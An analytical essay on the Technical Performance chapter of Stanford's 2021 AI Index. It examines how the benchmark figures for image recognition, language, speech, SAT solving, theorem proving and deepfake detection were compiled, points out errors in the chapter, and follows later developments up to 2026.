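# The Technical Performance Chapter of the 2021 AI Index

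## What the chapter was, how it was compiled and how it was received

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) publishes the AI Index, a recurring report that gathers data on AI research, investment, jobs, education, law and the performance of AI systems on tests. The project began within the One Hundred Year Study on AI, a long-running Stanford programme. HAI announced the fourth edition on 3 March 2021 in *The 2021 AI Index* (2021). An eleven-member steering committee from Stanford, Harvard, the McKinsey Global Institute and elsewhere oversaw that edition, with Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, as co-chair.

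"Technical Performance", the second of the report's seven chapters, covers what AI systems could do by the start of 2021: recognise images and speech, detect deepfakes (videos in which a neural network has replaced or synthesised a face), answer questions about a text, prove theorems, plan chemical syntheses and predict the shapes of proteins. In 2020 the report's team asked more than 140 readers what to improve. Technical performance was among the main answers, and according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) the team enlarged the chapter and did more of its own analysis for it.

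The first AI Index came out in 2017, as Gray (2017) reported for the World Economic Forum in *These charts will change how you see the rise of artificial intelligence*. The third appeared at the very end of 2019, and the fourth slipped by a few months to March 2021, so no edition is dated 2020. The list of past editions in AIhub's *2022 artificial intelligence index report published* (2022) therefore goes directly from 2021 to 2019.

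### Where the numbers came from

Most of the chapter relies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems built by different people. The AI Index team usually collected scores that others had published rather than running the systems itself. The appendix to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) explains how it did this.

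Some scores came from leaderboards that contest organisers keep online. Other organisers, including the team behind a yearly contest in answering questions about pictures, sent their figures directly. Companies also supplied data. Intento, a start-up that evaluates translation software, counted the translation services on the market. PostEra, a drug-discovery start-up, provided the number of molecule designs that scientists had sent to a project it worked on. The charts for protein folding and the language model GPT-3 were adapted from DeepMind's blog and OpenAI's own paper, respectively. In these last two cases, the company that drew the original chart also had the most to gain from a steep curve, though this does not make the figures wrong.

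The team searched arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, for image recognition results. It dated each result by the day the paper first appeared but took the score from the paper's latest version, so the chart can show a score at an earlier date than anyone achieved it. The appendix describes a search that stopped on 17 November 2019, although the chart's top entry dates from January 2021. That passage is presumably left over from the previous edition, and it is hard to know how much of the rest still applied.

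Papers with Code, a free website that linked machine-learning papers to their software and ranked results by task, filled many of the gaps. Its curators scraped some of the tables and filled in others by hand, and volunteers added a large part of the data according to their own interests. Coverage of medicine and bioinformatics was thin because much of that work is in paywalled journals. If the paper with the best result was missing, the chart's top score would be too low.

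Meta, which owned the site, closed it without notice in July 2025, according to *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) by Codesota, which aims to succeed it. The old address now leads to a page of trending papers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The data remain public, as Coursera notes, so a reader can check the chapter's old scores but cannot follow newer results in the same tables. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, Niels Rogge of Hugging Face, posting as nielz_r, has since described an attempt to rebuild the site with AI agents that read papers and generate the leaderboards.

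Two parts of the chapter are original research that had not appeared elsewhere. Lars Kotthoff of the University of Wyoming measured progress in solving logical formulas, and Geoff Sutcliffe, Christian Suttner and Raymond Perrault did the same for software that proves theorems.

The last page summarises a short survey of AI experts, who named AlphaFold and GPT-3 far more often than anything else as the most impressive advance of 2020. For 2021 they expected more systems built on pretrained models, which are large networks that developers adapt to narrower tasks instead of training new ones from scratch. That forecast has held up, but the survey is weak evidence because the page gives neither the number of respondents nor the way the team chose them. The page also incorrectly describes AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as "a model for molecular assay".

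### How to read the ImageNet charts

The chapter's first benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs that researchers at Stanford and Princeton created in 2009. In its best-known test, a system names the main object in a photograph. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which the system's first choice is the correct label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the system's five best guesses.

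The charts plot the best score reported for any system by a given date. The line therefore joins results from different systems and laboratories, and it can never go down, because a worse result does not replace a better one. It shows how well the strongest published system did under test conditions. A typical system, or the same system running on a phone, may do much worse.

By January 2021, the best top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was 90.2% for systems trained with extra data and 86.5% for systems trained without it. The extra data consists of photographs from outside ImageNet, for instance from Instagram, which developers use to train a system before training it on ImageNet itself. The best system with extra data made 9.8 errors per hundred images, more than a quarter fewer than the 13.5 made by the best system without it. Some of the progress among systems with extra data therefore came from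 access to more photographs.

Top-5 accuracy was 98.8% with extra data and 97.9% without. Here the chart also shows a human baseline of 94.9% on the same test. According to the chapter's footnotes, this comes from one Stanford graduate student, who practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% of them (about 77) wrong. Chance in which images came up could shift that figure by roughly one percentage point either way, too little to explain the lead of almost four points with extra data. But one student's results cannot show how much people differ from each other, or how a panel of specialists would have done on a test that includes many breeds of dog. The chapter calls the baseline "very rough", which is fair, and the 2019 edition carried a similar warning.

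A top-5 score of 98.8% also leaves little room for improvement. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes between systems. The curve then flattens even if the technology is still improving. The team listed three harder variants of ImageNet, one with confusing backgrounds, one with damaged images and one with drawings instead of photographs, and planned to wait a couple of years before charting them.

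The scores come from ImageNet's validation images, whose answers are public. The appendix reports that results on the hidden test images do not differ significantly. The team used ensembles, groups of models that pool their answers, for the three earliest systems in the chart and single models for papers from 2014 onwards. Ensembles usually score higher than their members, so the chart probably understates the improvement slightly.

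The text around these charts contains some obvious slips. It describes ImageNet as having "200 classes", but the contest used 1,000, the figure given in the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019). One of the harder variants has 200 classes, which may explain the mix-up. The text also describes the "error rate" as improving from around 85% to almost 99%. Those figures are accuracies, and the error rate fell from about 15% to about 1%.

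The overview also lists progress in "concept learning", but the chapter has no section on it. The 2019 AI Index had a section on the Omniglot Challenge, a set of five tasks about learning new handwritten characters from very few examples. Systems had improved notably on one of the five and less on the other four. Omitting this section matters more than the typing errors, because it was one of the few places where the Index had recorded slow progress. The 2019 edition had even raised the question of how to measure tasks on which the field was making no progress. The full report that Stanford HAI was distributing in November 2021 still contained the mistaken reference to concept learning and both wrong sentences.

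### The five headline claims

The chapter opens with five highlights. In the first, "Generative everything", it claims that AI systems could compose text, audio and images well enough that people had a hard time telling them from the real thing, at least "for some constrained applications". The evidence it presents is weaker than this claim. For images, it gives an automatic similarity score and a row of synthetic faces from 2014 to 2020, which become very realistic. For text, it gives GPT-3's accuracy on question sets, which doesn't measure whether the model's writing passes as human. The chapter has no measure of generated audio and no trial in which people tried to tell real from synthetic.

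The next theme is "the industrialization of computer vision", by which the team meant that accuracy was levelling off on the largest benchmarks while companies used more computing power to train systems faster, and that tools for deployed products were maturing. Two ImageNet series support this. The shortest time to train a standard image classifier fell from 6.2 minutes in December 2018 to 47 seconds in July 2020, while the number of specialised chips in the fastest machine rose from 640 to 4,096. Training became about eight times faster with more than six times as many chips, so most of the gain came from the added chips.

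The other series is the cost of training, which fell about 150-fold, from about $1,100 in October 2017 to $7.43 in 2020. The 2019 AI Index started the series from a $2,323 entry from the same month, which would make the fall more than 300-fold. Both versions measure the cost of training a system to 93% top-5 accuracy, an older standard well below the best systems of 2020.

The third claim is that language technology "outruns its evaluation metrics". Systems had passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, a test suite that researchers had built only because an earlier one had become too easy. This is another example of saturation. Of the five claims, this one has the most direct support, because the leaderboards are the evidence.

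"New analyses on reasoning" is mainly a claim about method. It refers to the two original studies, which offer ways to measure progress as the test set grows and to divide the credit for that progress among many systems. The fifth highlight is the claim that machine learning "is changing the game in healthcare and biology". Its examples are AlphaFold, chemical synthesis planning and PostEra's work on a COVID-19 drug. These are research results, and the chapter contains no figures on patients or approved medicines.

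### Press, policy and the case against benchmarks

On the day of publication, VentureBeat ran an interview with Clark, who took up the third claim: "We're running out of tests as fast as we can build them." He also pointed to speaker recognition, which identifies a person by voice, where the best error rate had fallen from about 8% in 2017 to under 1%. Clark inferred that the technology would spread quietly across the world. He may well have been right, but the chapter measured the technology's accuracy on a set of celebrity recordings, not how widely it was used. VentureBeat also noted that the team had dropped its data on self-driving cars and had left out fully autonomous weapons for lack of data.

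In April 2021, IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the engineering association IEEE, summarized the report in *15 Graphs You Need to See to Understand AI in 2021*. According to the repost by BINUS University (2021), the summary was for readers without time for the full 222 pages. Three of the first five graphs came from this chapter. They covered faster training, language tests that had become too easy, and AI's difficulty in spotting people drinking coffee on video.

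The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that advises governments, put the chapter on its AI policy site along with a post, also titled *The 2021 AI Index*, in which the Index team presented its findings. This was closer to a partnership than an outside assessment, because Clark also led an OECD working group. The team reproduced two graphs, of ImageNet accuracy and training cost, and concluded from them that "most AI systems are becoming more capable and less expensive to deploy". The graphs give limited support for this claim because they cover only image classifiers on one dataset and show the cost of training a system, not of running it. The team was more careful about bias, acknowledging that tests for it lag behind tests of performance.

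Neither VentureBeat nor the OECD post disputed the chapter's numbers. Later in 2021, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) objected to using benchmarks to measure general abilities. Its title refers to a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The paper compares benchmarks for "visual understanding" or "language understanding" to that museum. It argues that any dataset is finite and comes from a particular source, so a high score on it cannot establish a general ability. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what people say it measures.

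Raji and colleagues focus on two cases, ImageNet and the GLUE family of language tests, which includes SuperGLUE. ImageNet took its categories almost entirely from WordNet, an English-language dictionary database made for another purpose, and one analysis traced 45% of its images to the United States. GLUE's creators chose its tasks from about 30 proposals by colleagues, screening them largely on practical grounds such as licensing. Raji and colleagues add that an average score over such tasks has no clear meaning, because a gain of one percentage point may be trivial on one task and vital on another. They also show how claims about benchmark results become exaggerated. When Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE in January 2021, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI".

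DeBERTa tops the chapter's SuperGLUE chart. The chapter's detailed text reports that the average score had exceeded the human baseline, but cautions that this did not mean AI had surpassed people on every task. The objection is therefore weaker against that text than against the chapter's highlights, where "human level performance" appears without that caution, and against the OECD post.

Clark had argued for shared tests, telling VentureBeat that unless everyone runs their systems against the same set, discussion of bias stays vague and people who want to pretend the problem doesn't exist can keep doing so. The history that Raji and colleagues recount partly supports him. Before the US standards institute NIST published a common face database in the 1990s, nobody could make informed comparisons between face-recognition programs. Raji and colleagues favor narrow benchmarks tied to a concrete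 task, with audits and error analysis for the broader questions. They disagree with Clark about the single summary score. Clark hoped that common tests would bring "holistic accountability", while Raji and colleagues warn that an overall average can hide poor results for minority groups, which a test for bias has to find.

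## Tests of vision, language, speech and logical reasoning

The chapter's scores for vision, language and speech are easy to compare, but what they mean depends on how the testers chose questions and counted errors. The two original studies of logical reasoning need more explanation because they report more than the best score.

### Vision and language

The 150-fold fall in the cost of training an ImageNet classifier was measured on DAWNBench, a Stanford benchmark that let entrants vary the network, the software and the cloud provider. Stanford HAI credits both better algorithms and cheaper cloud computing, but their effects can't be separated in this data. The chapter's figures on training time mix fewer causes, because they come from a contest in which every entrant used the same network design.

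In face recognition, NIST measures how often a program fails to match a photograph to the right person. On mugshots and visa photos that rate fell from close to 50% to a fraction of a percent in about four years. NIST's set of "wild" photos from public websites is a weaker test. The appendix mentions that some of its identity labels are wrong, so even a perfect program would seem to fail on some photos, and that developers may have collected the same photos themselves.

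SuperGLUE, launched in May 2019, averages scores on language tasks such as picking the more likely cause of an event or working out who a pronoun refers to. DeBERTa passed the human baseline by only half a point, scoring 90.3 against 89.8.

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) tests reading. A system gets a short article and a question, and its F1 score depends on how much its answer overlaps with the correct one. If the right answer is "June 1944" and the system gives "6 June 1944", two of its three words are right and no correct word is missing, so its F1 is 0.8. On SQuAD 1.1, the best system took 25 months to pass the human score of 91.2. SQuAD 2.0 added more than 50,000 questions that the text doesn't answer, and systems took ten months to outperform people on it. The two periods aren't quite comparable, because teams starting on SQuAD 2.0 in May 2018 could build on systems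 that were only four months away from beating people on the first version.

The chapter uses a different chart for OpenAI's GPT-3, because nobody had trained it for any one test. GPT-3 averaged 42.6% over 42 tests with no worked examples in its prompt, 51.0% with one example and 57.4% with a few. The examples don't change the model's internal settings. The averages are hard to interpret on their own, since 57% is poor on yes-or-no questions and may be good on open ones, and the chart has no human baseline. The comparison with smaller models is more useful. Accuracy rose with model size, and it rose faster with a few examples than with none. GPT-3 still scored lower than specialised systems on SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0.

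People were also ahead on two tests that combine pictures with language. In Visual Question Answering, the best system of 2020 scored 76.4%, against 80.8% for people. In Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a system must pick the right answer out of four and then the right reason out of four, so guessing would score about 6%. The best score rose from 44 in 2018 to 70.5 in 2020, against 85 for people. That is a 60.2% gain over the 2018 score, though Stanford HAI describes it as a gain over the top system of 2019.

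The team expected that language tests would have to become harder. By 2026, tests of AI had become hard enough to include research mathematics. That February, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

### Speech

LibriSpeech consists of about 1,000 hours of audiobook speech. The measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words per hundred words spoken. The best systems had reached 1.4% on the clearer recordings and 2.6% on the less clear ones. Stanford HAI took the shrinking gap between the two as evidence that speech recognition had become much more robust. The gap is given as less than one point in the text, but it is 1.2 points in the charts.

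The chapter reports on *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020), which tested speech recognition services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on thousands of snippets from interviews with 42 white and 73 Black speakers. The services made 19 errors per hundred words for white speakers and 35 for Black speakers, with more than 40 for Black men. The gap between white and Black speakers was similar at all five companies.

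Even the error rate for white speakers is more than 13 times the 1.4% on LibriSpeech. This is partly because the comparison is between commercial products from 2019 and the best research systems, and partly because conversation is harder to transcribe than a book read aloud. But even a very low error rate could not have shown the racial gap if it was a single average over audiobook readers.

The speaker recognition figure is also easy to misread. The best equal error rate in 2020 on VoxCeleb, a set of celebrity recordings, was 0.6%. The equal error rate is measured at the setting where a system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right speaker. Stanford HAI restates the result as a 99.4% ability to attribute speech to a given speaker, and treats it as a proxy for picking one voice out of 6,000. But a system that wrongly accepts 0.6% of strangers would accept about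 36 out of 6,000.

### Fifteen SAT solvers on the same problems

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. For instance, the formula "(A or B) and not A" is true when A is false and B is true. Each added variable doubles the number of possible assignments, and formulas from industry can have millions of variables. Engineers use SAT solvers to design circuits, check software and plan schedules.

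The SAT Competition, a yearly contest, has ranked solvers since 2002. Its results are hard to compare across years because the problems and the computers change. For the chapter, Lars Kotthoff ran 15 solvers on the same hardware and the same 400 problems, those of the 2020 main track. The solvers were the first-ranked, median-ranked and last-ranked from each contest between 2016 and 2020. Each had up to 5,000 seconds of processor time per problem.

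The winners of 2016, 2017 and 2018 performed about equally. The solvers of 2019 and 2020 were much faster. The median solver of 2019 beat every earlier winner, and the median solver of 2020 nearly matched the winner of 2019.

The chart's title misleadingly refers to the total time to solve all 400 problems. Its axis ends at two million seconds, which is 400 times 5,000, so Kotthoff apparently counted each problem a solver failed to finish as 5,000 seconds. The contest's penalty is harsher, at twice the time limit, according to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. The chart makes weak solvers look somewhat closer to strong ones than the contest's scoring would.

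Only the 2020 solvers ran on problems from their own contest. The older solvers ran on problems from a later contest, which their developers could not have prepared for. This may have exaggerated the improvement in 2020, but it does not explain the 2019 jump well, because the 2019 solvers also ran on a later contest's problems.

### Dividing the credit

A developer can come first by adding one small trick to last year's winning solver, even though most of the new solver's performance comes from the old one. Speed alone therefore doesn't show who advanced the field. To address this, Kotthoff used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, by Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, had already applied it to SAT solvers.

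Suppose that solver A can solve 60 problems alone, that a later solver B can solve 80, and that together they cover 85. If A comes first, it contributes 60 and B adds 25. If B comes first, it contributes 80 and A adds only 5. The ordinary Shapley value is the average over both orders:

- A gets (60 + 5) / 2 = 32.5
- B gets (25 + 80) / 2 = 52.5

But A came first, and at the time no other solver could handle any of its 60 problems. *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time* (Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues, 2018) introduced the temporal Shapley value, which averages only over orders that fit the dates. Only one order does here, so A gets 60 and B gets 25. Under either method the credits add up to 85.

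Let v(S) be the performance of a set S of solvers when the best one in the set handles each problem. Solver i's credit is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all permitted orders, where S is the set of solvers before i in each order. Solvers from the same year may come in any order among themselves, so they share credit as under the ordinary Shapley value.

The choice of method can change the ranking a lot. In an example from Kotthoff and colleagues, a new algorithm solves two problems, each of which an older algorithm had already solved. The ordinary value gives the new algorithm a credit of 1, and the temporal value gives it 0. When they compared versions of the sorting method quicksort, the newest (2009) was the fastest, but a version from 1961 received the most credit.

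In the chapter, Kotthoff measured each solver's contribution to the state of the art by the processor time it saved instead of the problems it solved. The 2016 solvers score highest only because the analysis includes no earlier solvers to compare them with. Among the rest, Kissat, the 2020 winner, scores highest. Almost all its changes were more efficient data structures and algorithms, which Kotthoff took as proof of what good engineering can do. Candy and smallsat, the top contributors in 2017 and 2019, relied mainly on better heuristics, or rules of thumb for guiding the search. Both lost their contests to versions of a solver called Maple that contributed less.

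Kotthoff concluded that new techniques and better implementations had contributed equally, but the method alone can't support that conclusion. The temporal Shapley value measures how much a solver contributed. Deciding whether the gain came from a new idea or from cleaner code still requires reading about the solver.

The sample is also small. Kotthoff and colleagues used 121 solvers in 2018, while the chapter uses three per year, and a missing solver's credit goes to later solvers. This matters particularly for Kissat, which its developer, Armin Biere (2023), describes as an improved and optimised version of CaDiCaL, a 2019 solver that introduced a technique called target phases. CaDiCaL is not among the chapter's 15 solvers, so some of Kissat's credit, including credit for target phases, probably belongs to CaDiCaL.

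### SAT solvers written by AI

The two best solvers in the 2025 contest were still versions of Kissat, although who edits the code has changed. In July 2026 Kissat's author received an award for open-source solvers that many contest winners had built on, according to the University of Freiburg's *FLoC 2026 Olympics Medals* (2026).

In AutoSAT, an early and narrow attempt by Yiwen Sun and co-authors, a language model could rewrite a few heuristics in a simplified solver. The result beat Kissat on 4 of 19 sets of problems. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave language models whole solvers to work on. Their system, SATLUTION, started from five solvers from the 2024 contest. Across 70 rounds, AI agents planned changes, edited the code and tested it on that year's problems, and the system discarded versions that crashed or gave wrong answers.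 The agents did worse without the rules people had written for them.

The best resulting solver then solved 347 of the 2025 contest's problems, none of which had been used to develop it. The contest winner solved 334 on the same machines. Yu and colleagues present this as a victory over human design, but a language model helped create the contest winner, according to *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026), so the result compares one way of using AI with another.

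Green, Le Goues and Brown had a coding agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new solver for each of 189 families of problems. On average, a solver cost $37 and took an hour and a half to write. They tested each solver on problems withheld from the agent and compared it with whichever of four past contest winners did best on that family. The new solvers were about five times faster on average, including the time needed to check their answers, and did at least as well on 64% of the families. One solver recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and rejects them because the board has too few rows.

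A solver's answers can be checked without trusting the AI's code. If the solver finds a satisfying assignment, a short program can check it against the formula. If the solver reports that none exists, it must supply a proof, which a separate, formally verified checker examines.

Green and colleagues also write that a general solver, built from over a hundred of their prototypes, won "the SAT track" of the 2026 contest. That phrase probably refers to the ranking on satisfiable formulas or to an award for AI-written solvers. The solver satsuma-iter+kissat won the main track with 276 problems solved, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by SAtRes, a research group in Karlsruhe. The SAT Competition now gives separate awards to AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers and bars them from the regular prizes, so its list of regular winners no longer shows the best performance of any solver.

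### Theorem proving and the growing test set

An automated theorem prover starts from axioms and a conjecture, both written in formal logic, and tries to derive the conjecture by sound steps. Geoff Sutcliffe, Christian Suttner and Raymond Perrault measured progress from 1997 to 2020 with the TPTP, a library of test problems from mathematics, software verification, philosophy and other fields that had 23,291 problems in June 2020. A companion library stores the available provers' results on these problems, so the researchers could look up when a prover first solved each one.

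Tracking only the problems that were in the library at the start would be simple and unambiguous, but it would ignore everything users have added since. New problems are hard to include because nobody can run all the old provers on them. Sutcliffe, Suttner and Perrault therefore assumed that if current provers fail on a new problem, earlier ones would have failed too, and they added such problems to the totals for earlier years. They left out new problems that current provers could solve, since older provers might have solved them as well.

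Suppose provers have solved 40 of 100 problems, and users then add 30 that no prover can solve. The earlier figure drops from 40% to 31% (40 of 130). If provers later solve 13 of the new problems, the line rises to 41% (53 of 130), while a chart of the original 100 would have stayed at 40%. If users had also added 50 problems that provers could solve immediately, the chart would leave them out and still show 41%, although provers could solve 57% of all the problems (103 of 180).

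The chapter's overall result for 2020, 49.2%, is not a success rate, because the method removes many of the easier problems and so makes the figure too low. Only its change over time is informative. The percentage also cannot fall, because a problem stays counted as solved once any prover has solved it. Stanford HAI's remark that the percentage "climbs consistently" is therefore weaker evidence of progress than it sounds.

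The line rose fastest between 2008 and 2013. One category had another burst in 2014 and 2015, when the prover Vampire became able to read problems of that type. After that the line flattened, and the three researchers saw "no indication of rapid advances or breakthroughs in the last few years". But they called machine learning a potential game-changer, because some provers had begun using it to choose relevant axioms and decide which formula to work on next.

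The slow pace continued for provers of this kind. The provers of November 2015 could solve 78% of about 25,000 TPTP problems, and those of June 2023 could solve 80%. These figures are far above 49.2% mainly because they include problems that provers could already solve when the problems were added to the library. Provers still solved about 1,000 problems for the first time in those years. One possible reason for the slowdown is that developers spent their time making provers handle more types of logic. Another is that much of the machine-learning work focused on large collections of similar problems, which helps less with a library as mixed as the TPTP.

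### Proofs from language models

The breakthrough came from outside this line of work, when OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls it the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. Soon afterwards a DeepMind team used a system called AlphaProof Nexus to settle nine more Erdős problems. Aaronson notes in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that the system also wrote its proofs in full in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

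In the summer an OpenAI model solved ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. OpenAI also published Lean versions of these proofs. Willison (2026) points out that the company didn't say how many problems it had spent money on without solving. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success. Calculating a success rate for these models would require the number of failures, whereas the TPTP's records include every prover's failures.

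These models work differently from the provers in the chapter. Vampire needs a problem stated in formal logic and searches for a proof by applying fixed rules of inference, usually for a few minutes at most. Each step is sound because the rules are. A language model has learned from human writing, so it can start from a problem in ordinary English and bring in ideas from a distant part of mathematics, as OpenAI's model did for the unit distance problem. Its argument may be wrong, but Lean can check it.

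Sutcliffe, Suttner and Perrault were therefore right about the provers they studied and that machine learning could change the field, though they expected it to guide existing provers. Their chart would probably not have shown the change even if someone had continued it to 2026. It counts a problem as solved only when a prover available to the library's maintainer solves it, and OpenAI had not released the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture.

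## The deepfake detection chart and what it left out

The chapter's chart of deepfake detection also omits an important result that Facebook had published long before the chapter came out. The chart covers the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest that Facebook announced in September 2019 with Microsoft and several universities. Teams wrote programs that estimate how likely a video clip is to be a deepfake. Stanford HAI reports that log loss, the contest's score, dropped by about 0.5 between December 2019 and March 2020, and the chart's line ends at 0.19. The "Generative everything" highlight cites the contest as an indication of how well computers can tell real from synthetic material.

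Log loss is a score for probabilities, and lower is better. If a program gives a probability p that a clip is fake, its penalty is −ln(p) when the clip is fake and −ln(1 − p) when it is real. The score is the average penalty over all N clips, where y is 1 for a fake clip and 0 for a real one:

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ [y ln(p) + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

A program that gives a fake clip a 90% chance of being fake gets a loss of 0.105. One that gives the same clip a 1% chance gets a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. A program that always answers 50% gets ln 2, or 0.693, on any clips. The line on the chart fell by about 0.5 to reach 0.19, so it must have started at about 0.69. The chart therefore measures progress from no skill, rather than from the detectors that researchers already had in 2019.

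### How Facebook built the contest

*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook made the clips. Facebook paid 3,426 actors, who agreed to let software alter their faces, and filmed them in ordinary places without professional lighting or make-up. The finished dataset includes only 960 of the actors because Facebook ran short of time and computing power.

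Most of the fakes came from an autoencoder, the kind of network behind most deepfakes then online. It has one encoder, which compresses a picture of a face into a list of numbers, and two decoders, which turn the numbers back into a face. Both people in a swap share the encoder, so it learns what their pictures have in common, such as pose and lighting. Each decoder learns the features of one person. To make a fake, the software encodes a picture of person A and runs the result through person B's decoder, which produces B's face in A's pose. Training each pair took about a day on one graphics chip, and Facebook trained 6,683 pairs.

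The training set had 119,154 ten-second clips of 486 people, and 84% of the clips were fake. The public test set had 4,000 clips of 214 other people, half of them fake. The contest site, Kaggle, scored programs on these test clips and showed the results on a public leaderboard during the contest, so teams could respond to their scores. The 2,114 teams submitted 35,109 programs, about 17 each. A team that keeps the version that scores best on the leaderboard is partly selecting for luck on those 4,000 clips.

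Facebook therefore decided the prizes on a test set that teams never saw. (CASP, the protein-structure contest that the chapter also covers, is similarly blind.) This hidden set had 10,000 clips, again half of them fake. Facebook made half of the clips itself, with 260 new people, and took the other half from the internet. It also distorted many of its own clips, some with effects that the public test lacked, such as a filter that adds a dog's nose and ears to a face.

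### The hidden test

The chart's dates end in March 2020, and submissions closed on the 31st of that month, so the chart shows the public leaderboard. The text beside it mentions only a public dataset. Facebook (now Meta) ran the programs on the hidden clips in April and May and named the winners on 12 June, almost nine months before the chapter came out. The announcement, Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), called deepfake detection "still very much an unsolved problem".

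The winner was Selim Seferbekov, with a log loss of 0.4279, more than twice the figure at the end of the chart. Dolhansky and colleagues also give separate scores for the clips Facebook had made and those from the internet:

| Team | Public rank | Contest clips | Internet clips | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 | 0.4279 |
| WM | 37 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 | 0.4284 |
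| NTechLab | 6 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 | 0.4345 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 | 0.4347 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 | 0.4371 |

Seferbekov's score on the contest clips was close to the chart's 0.19, even though the clips showed new people, so tuning to the public leaderboard can explain only a small part of the gap. The main difficulty was the internet clips, on which all five winners scored close to the no-skill level of 0.693. NTechLab, the best of the five on contest clips, did worse than that level. The chart was a fair guide to how well programs handled Facebook's own kind of video but a very poor guide to how they would do on videos found online.

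Dolhansky and colleagues argue that skill on the contest clips did partly carry over to the internet clips. They cite the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real clip. The best AUC on the internet clips was 0.734, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. A program can have a fairly good AUC and still have a poor log loss, because AUC depends only on how the program ranks the clips, while log loss rises sharply when it assigns very high probabilities to wrong answers.

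Many of the successful programs were trained on faces with parts hidden, which discourages a network from relying on one telltale feature. None of the top programs used traditional forensic clues, such as the noise pattern a camera sensor leaves in an image.

### What the 65.18% probably means

Facebook also published scores of 82.56% for the best program on the public clips and 65.18% for Seferbekov's program on the hidden ones. The June announcement called these figures "accuracy", which normally means the share of clips a program classifies correctly. About two weeks later, Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) called them "average precision", which measures what share of the clips a program flags are fake as it flags more clips.

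Both percentages, 65.18% and 82.56%, are probably log losses restated as the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that a program gave to the right answer. Seferbekov's log loss was 0.42798, and exp(−0.42798) = 0.6518. Similarly, −ln(0.8256) = 0.192, which matches the 0.19 at the end of the chapter's chart. This is an inference, as neither page mentions such a conversion, but a match to four digits is unlikely to be a coincidence. An average precision of 65.18% would also be oddly low, since the best programs reached 75.3% on the internet clips alone.

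On this scale a program with no skill scores 50%. The share of clips that Seferbekov's program classified correctly may have been quite different from 65%.

### When fakes are rare

Half of the test clips were fake, but Dolhansky and colleagues write that fakes may make up less than one in a million of the videos people really upload. They therefore propose a measure called weighted precision:

weighted precision = TP / (TP + α × FP)

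TP is the number of true alarms, FP is the number of false alarms, and α is how many times larger the ratio of real videos to fakes is in practice than in the test. Suppose a detector raises 90 true alarms and 10 false ones in the test, so 90% of its alarms are right. If α is 100, the 10 false alarms count as 1,000, and 90 out of 1,090 alarms, or 8%, are right. If α is a million, about nine alarms in a million are right.

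When Seferbekov's program flagged only the internet clips it rated most likely to be fake, at a setting that caught one fake in ten, 98% of the clips it flagged were fake. With α at 100, that figure would fall to about 33% at the same setting.

Facebook ranked the teams by log loss because weighted precision can be extremely small and noisy. Log loss is a reasonable way to choose a winner, but it can't show whether a platform could use the winning program to scan every upload. The rarity of deepfakes matters less to a forensic expert who already suspects a particular video and wants more evidence.

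The problem remained in 2025, when Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues ran SAFE, a detection contest with videos from 13 recent generators. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* reports that no detector in the contest could work at false-alarm rates below 1%. If one upload in a thousand is fake, even a 1% rate produces about ten false alarms for every fake.

### Detection since 2021

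The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* measured detection by AUC on Celeb-DF, a dataset of fakes based on 590 YouTube videos of celebrities. The best score was 78 out of 100, or 0.78. AUC does not penalise overconfidence or account for how rare fakes are. Celeb-DF has since become nearly saturated. In July 2026, the developers of a commercial system reported that it scored 0.9985 on the dataset's second version (Miyachi and Uys, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, 2026).

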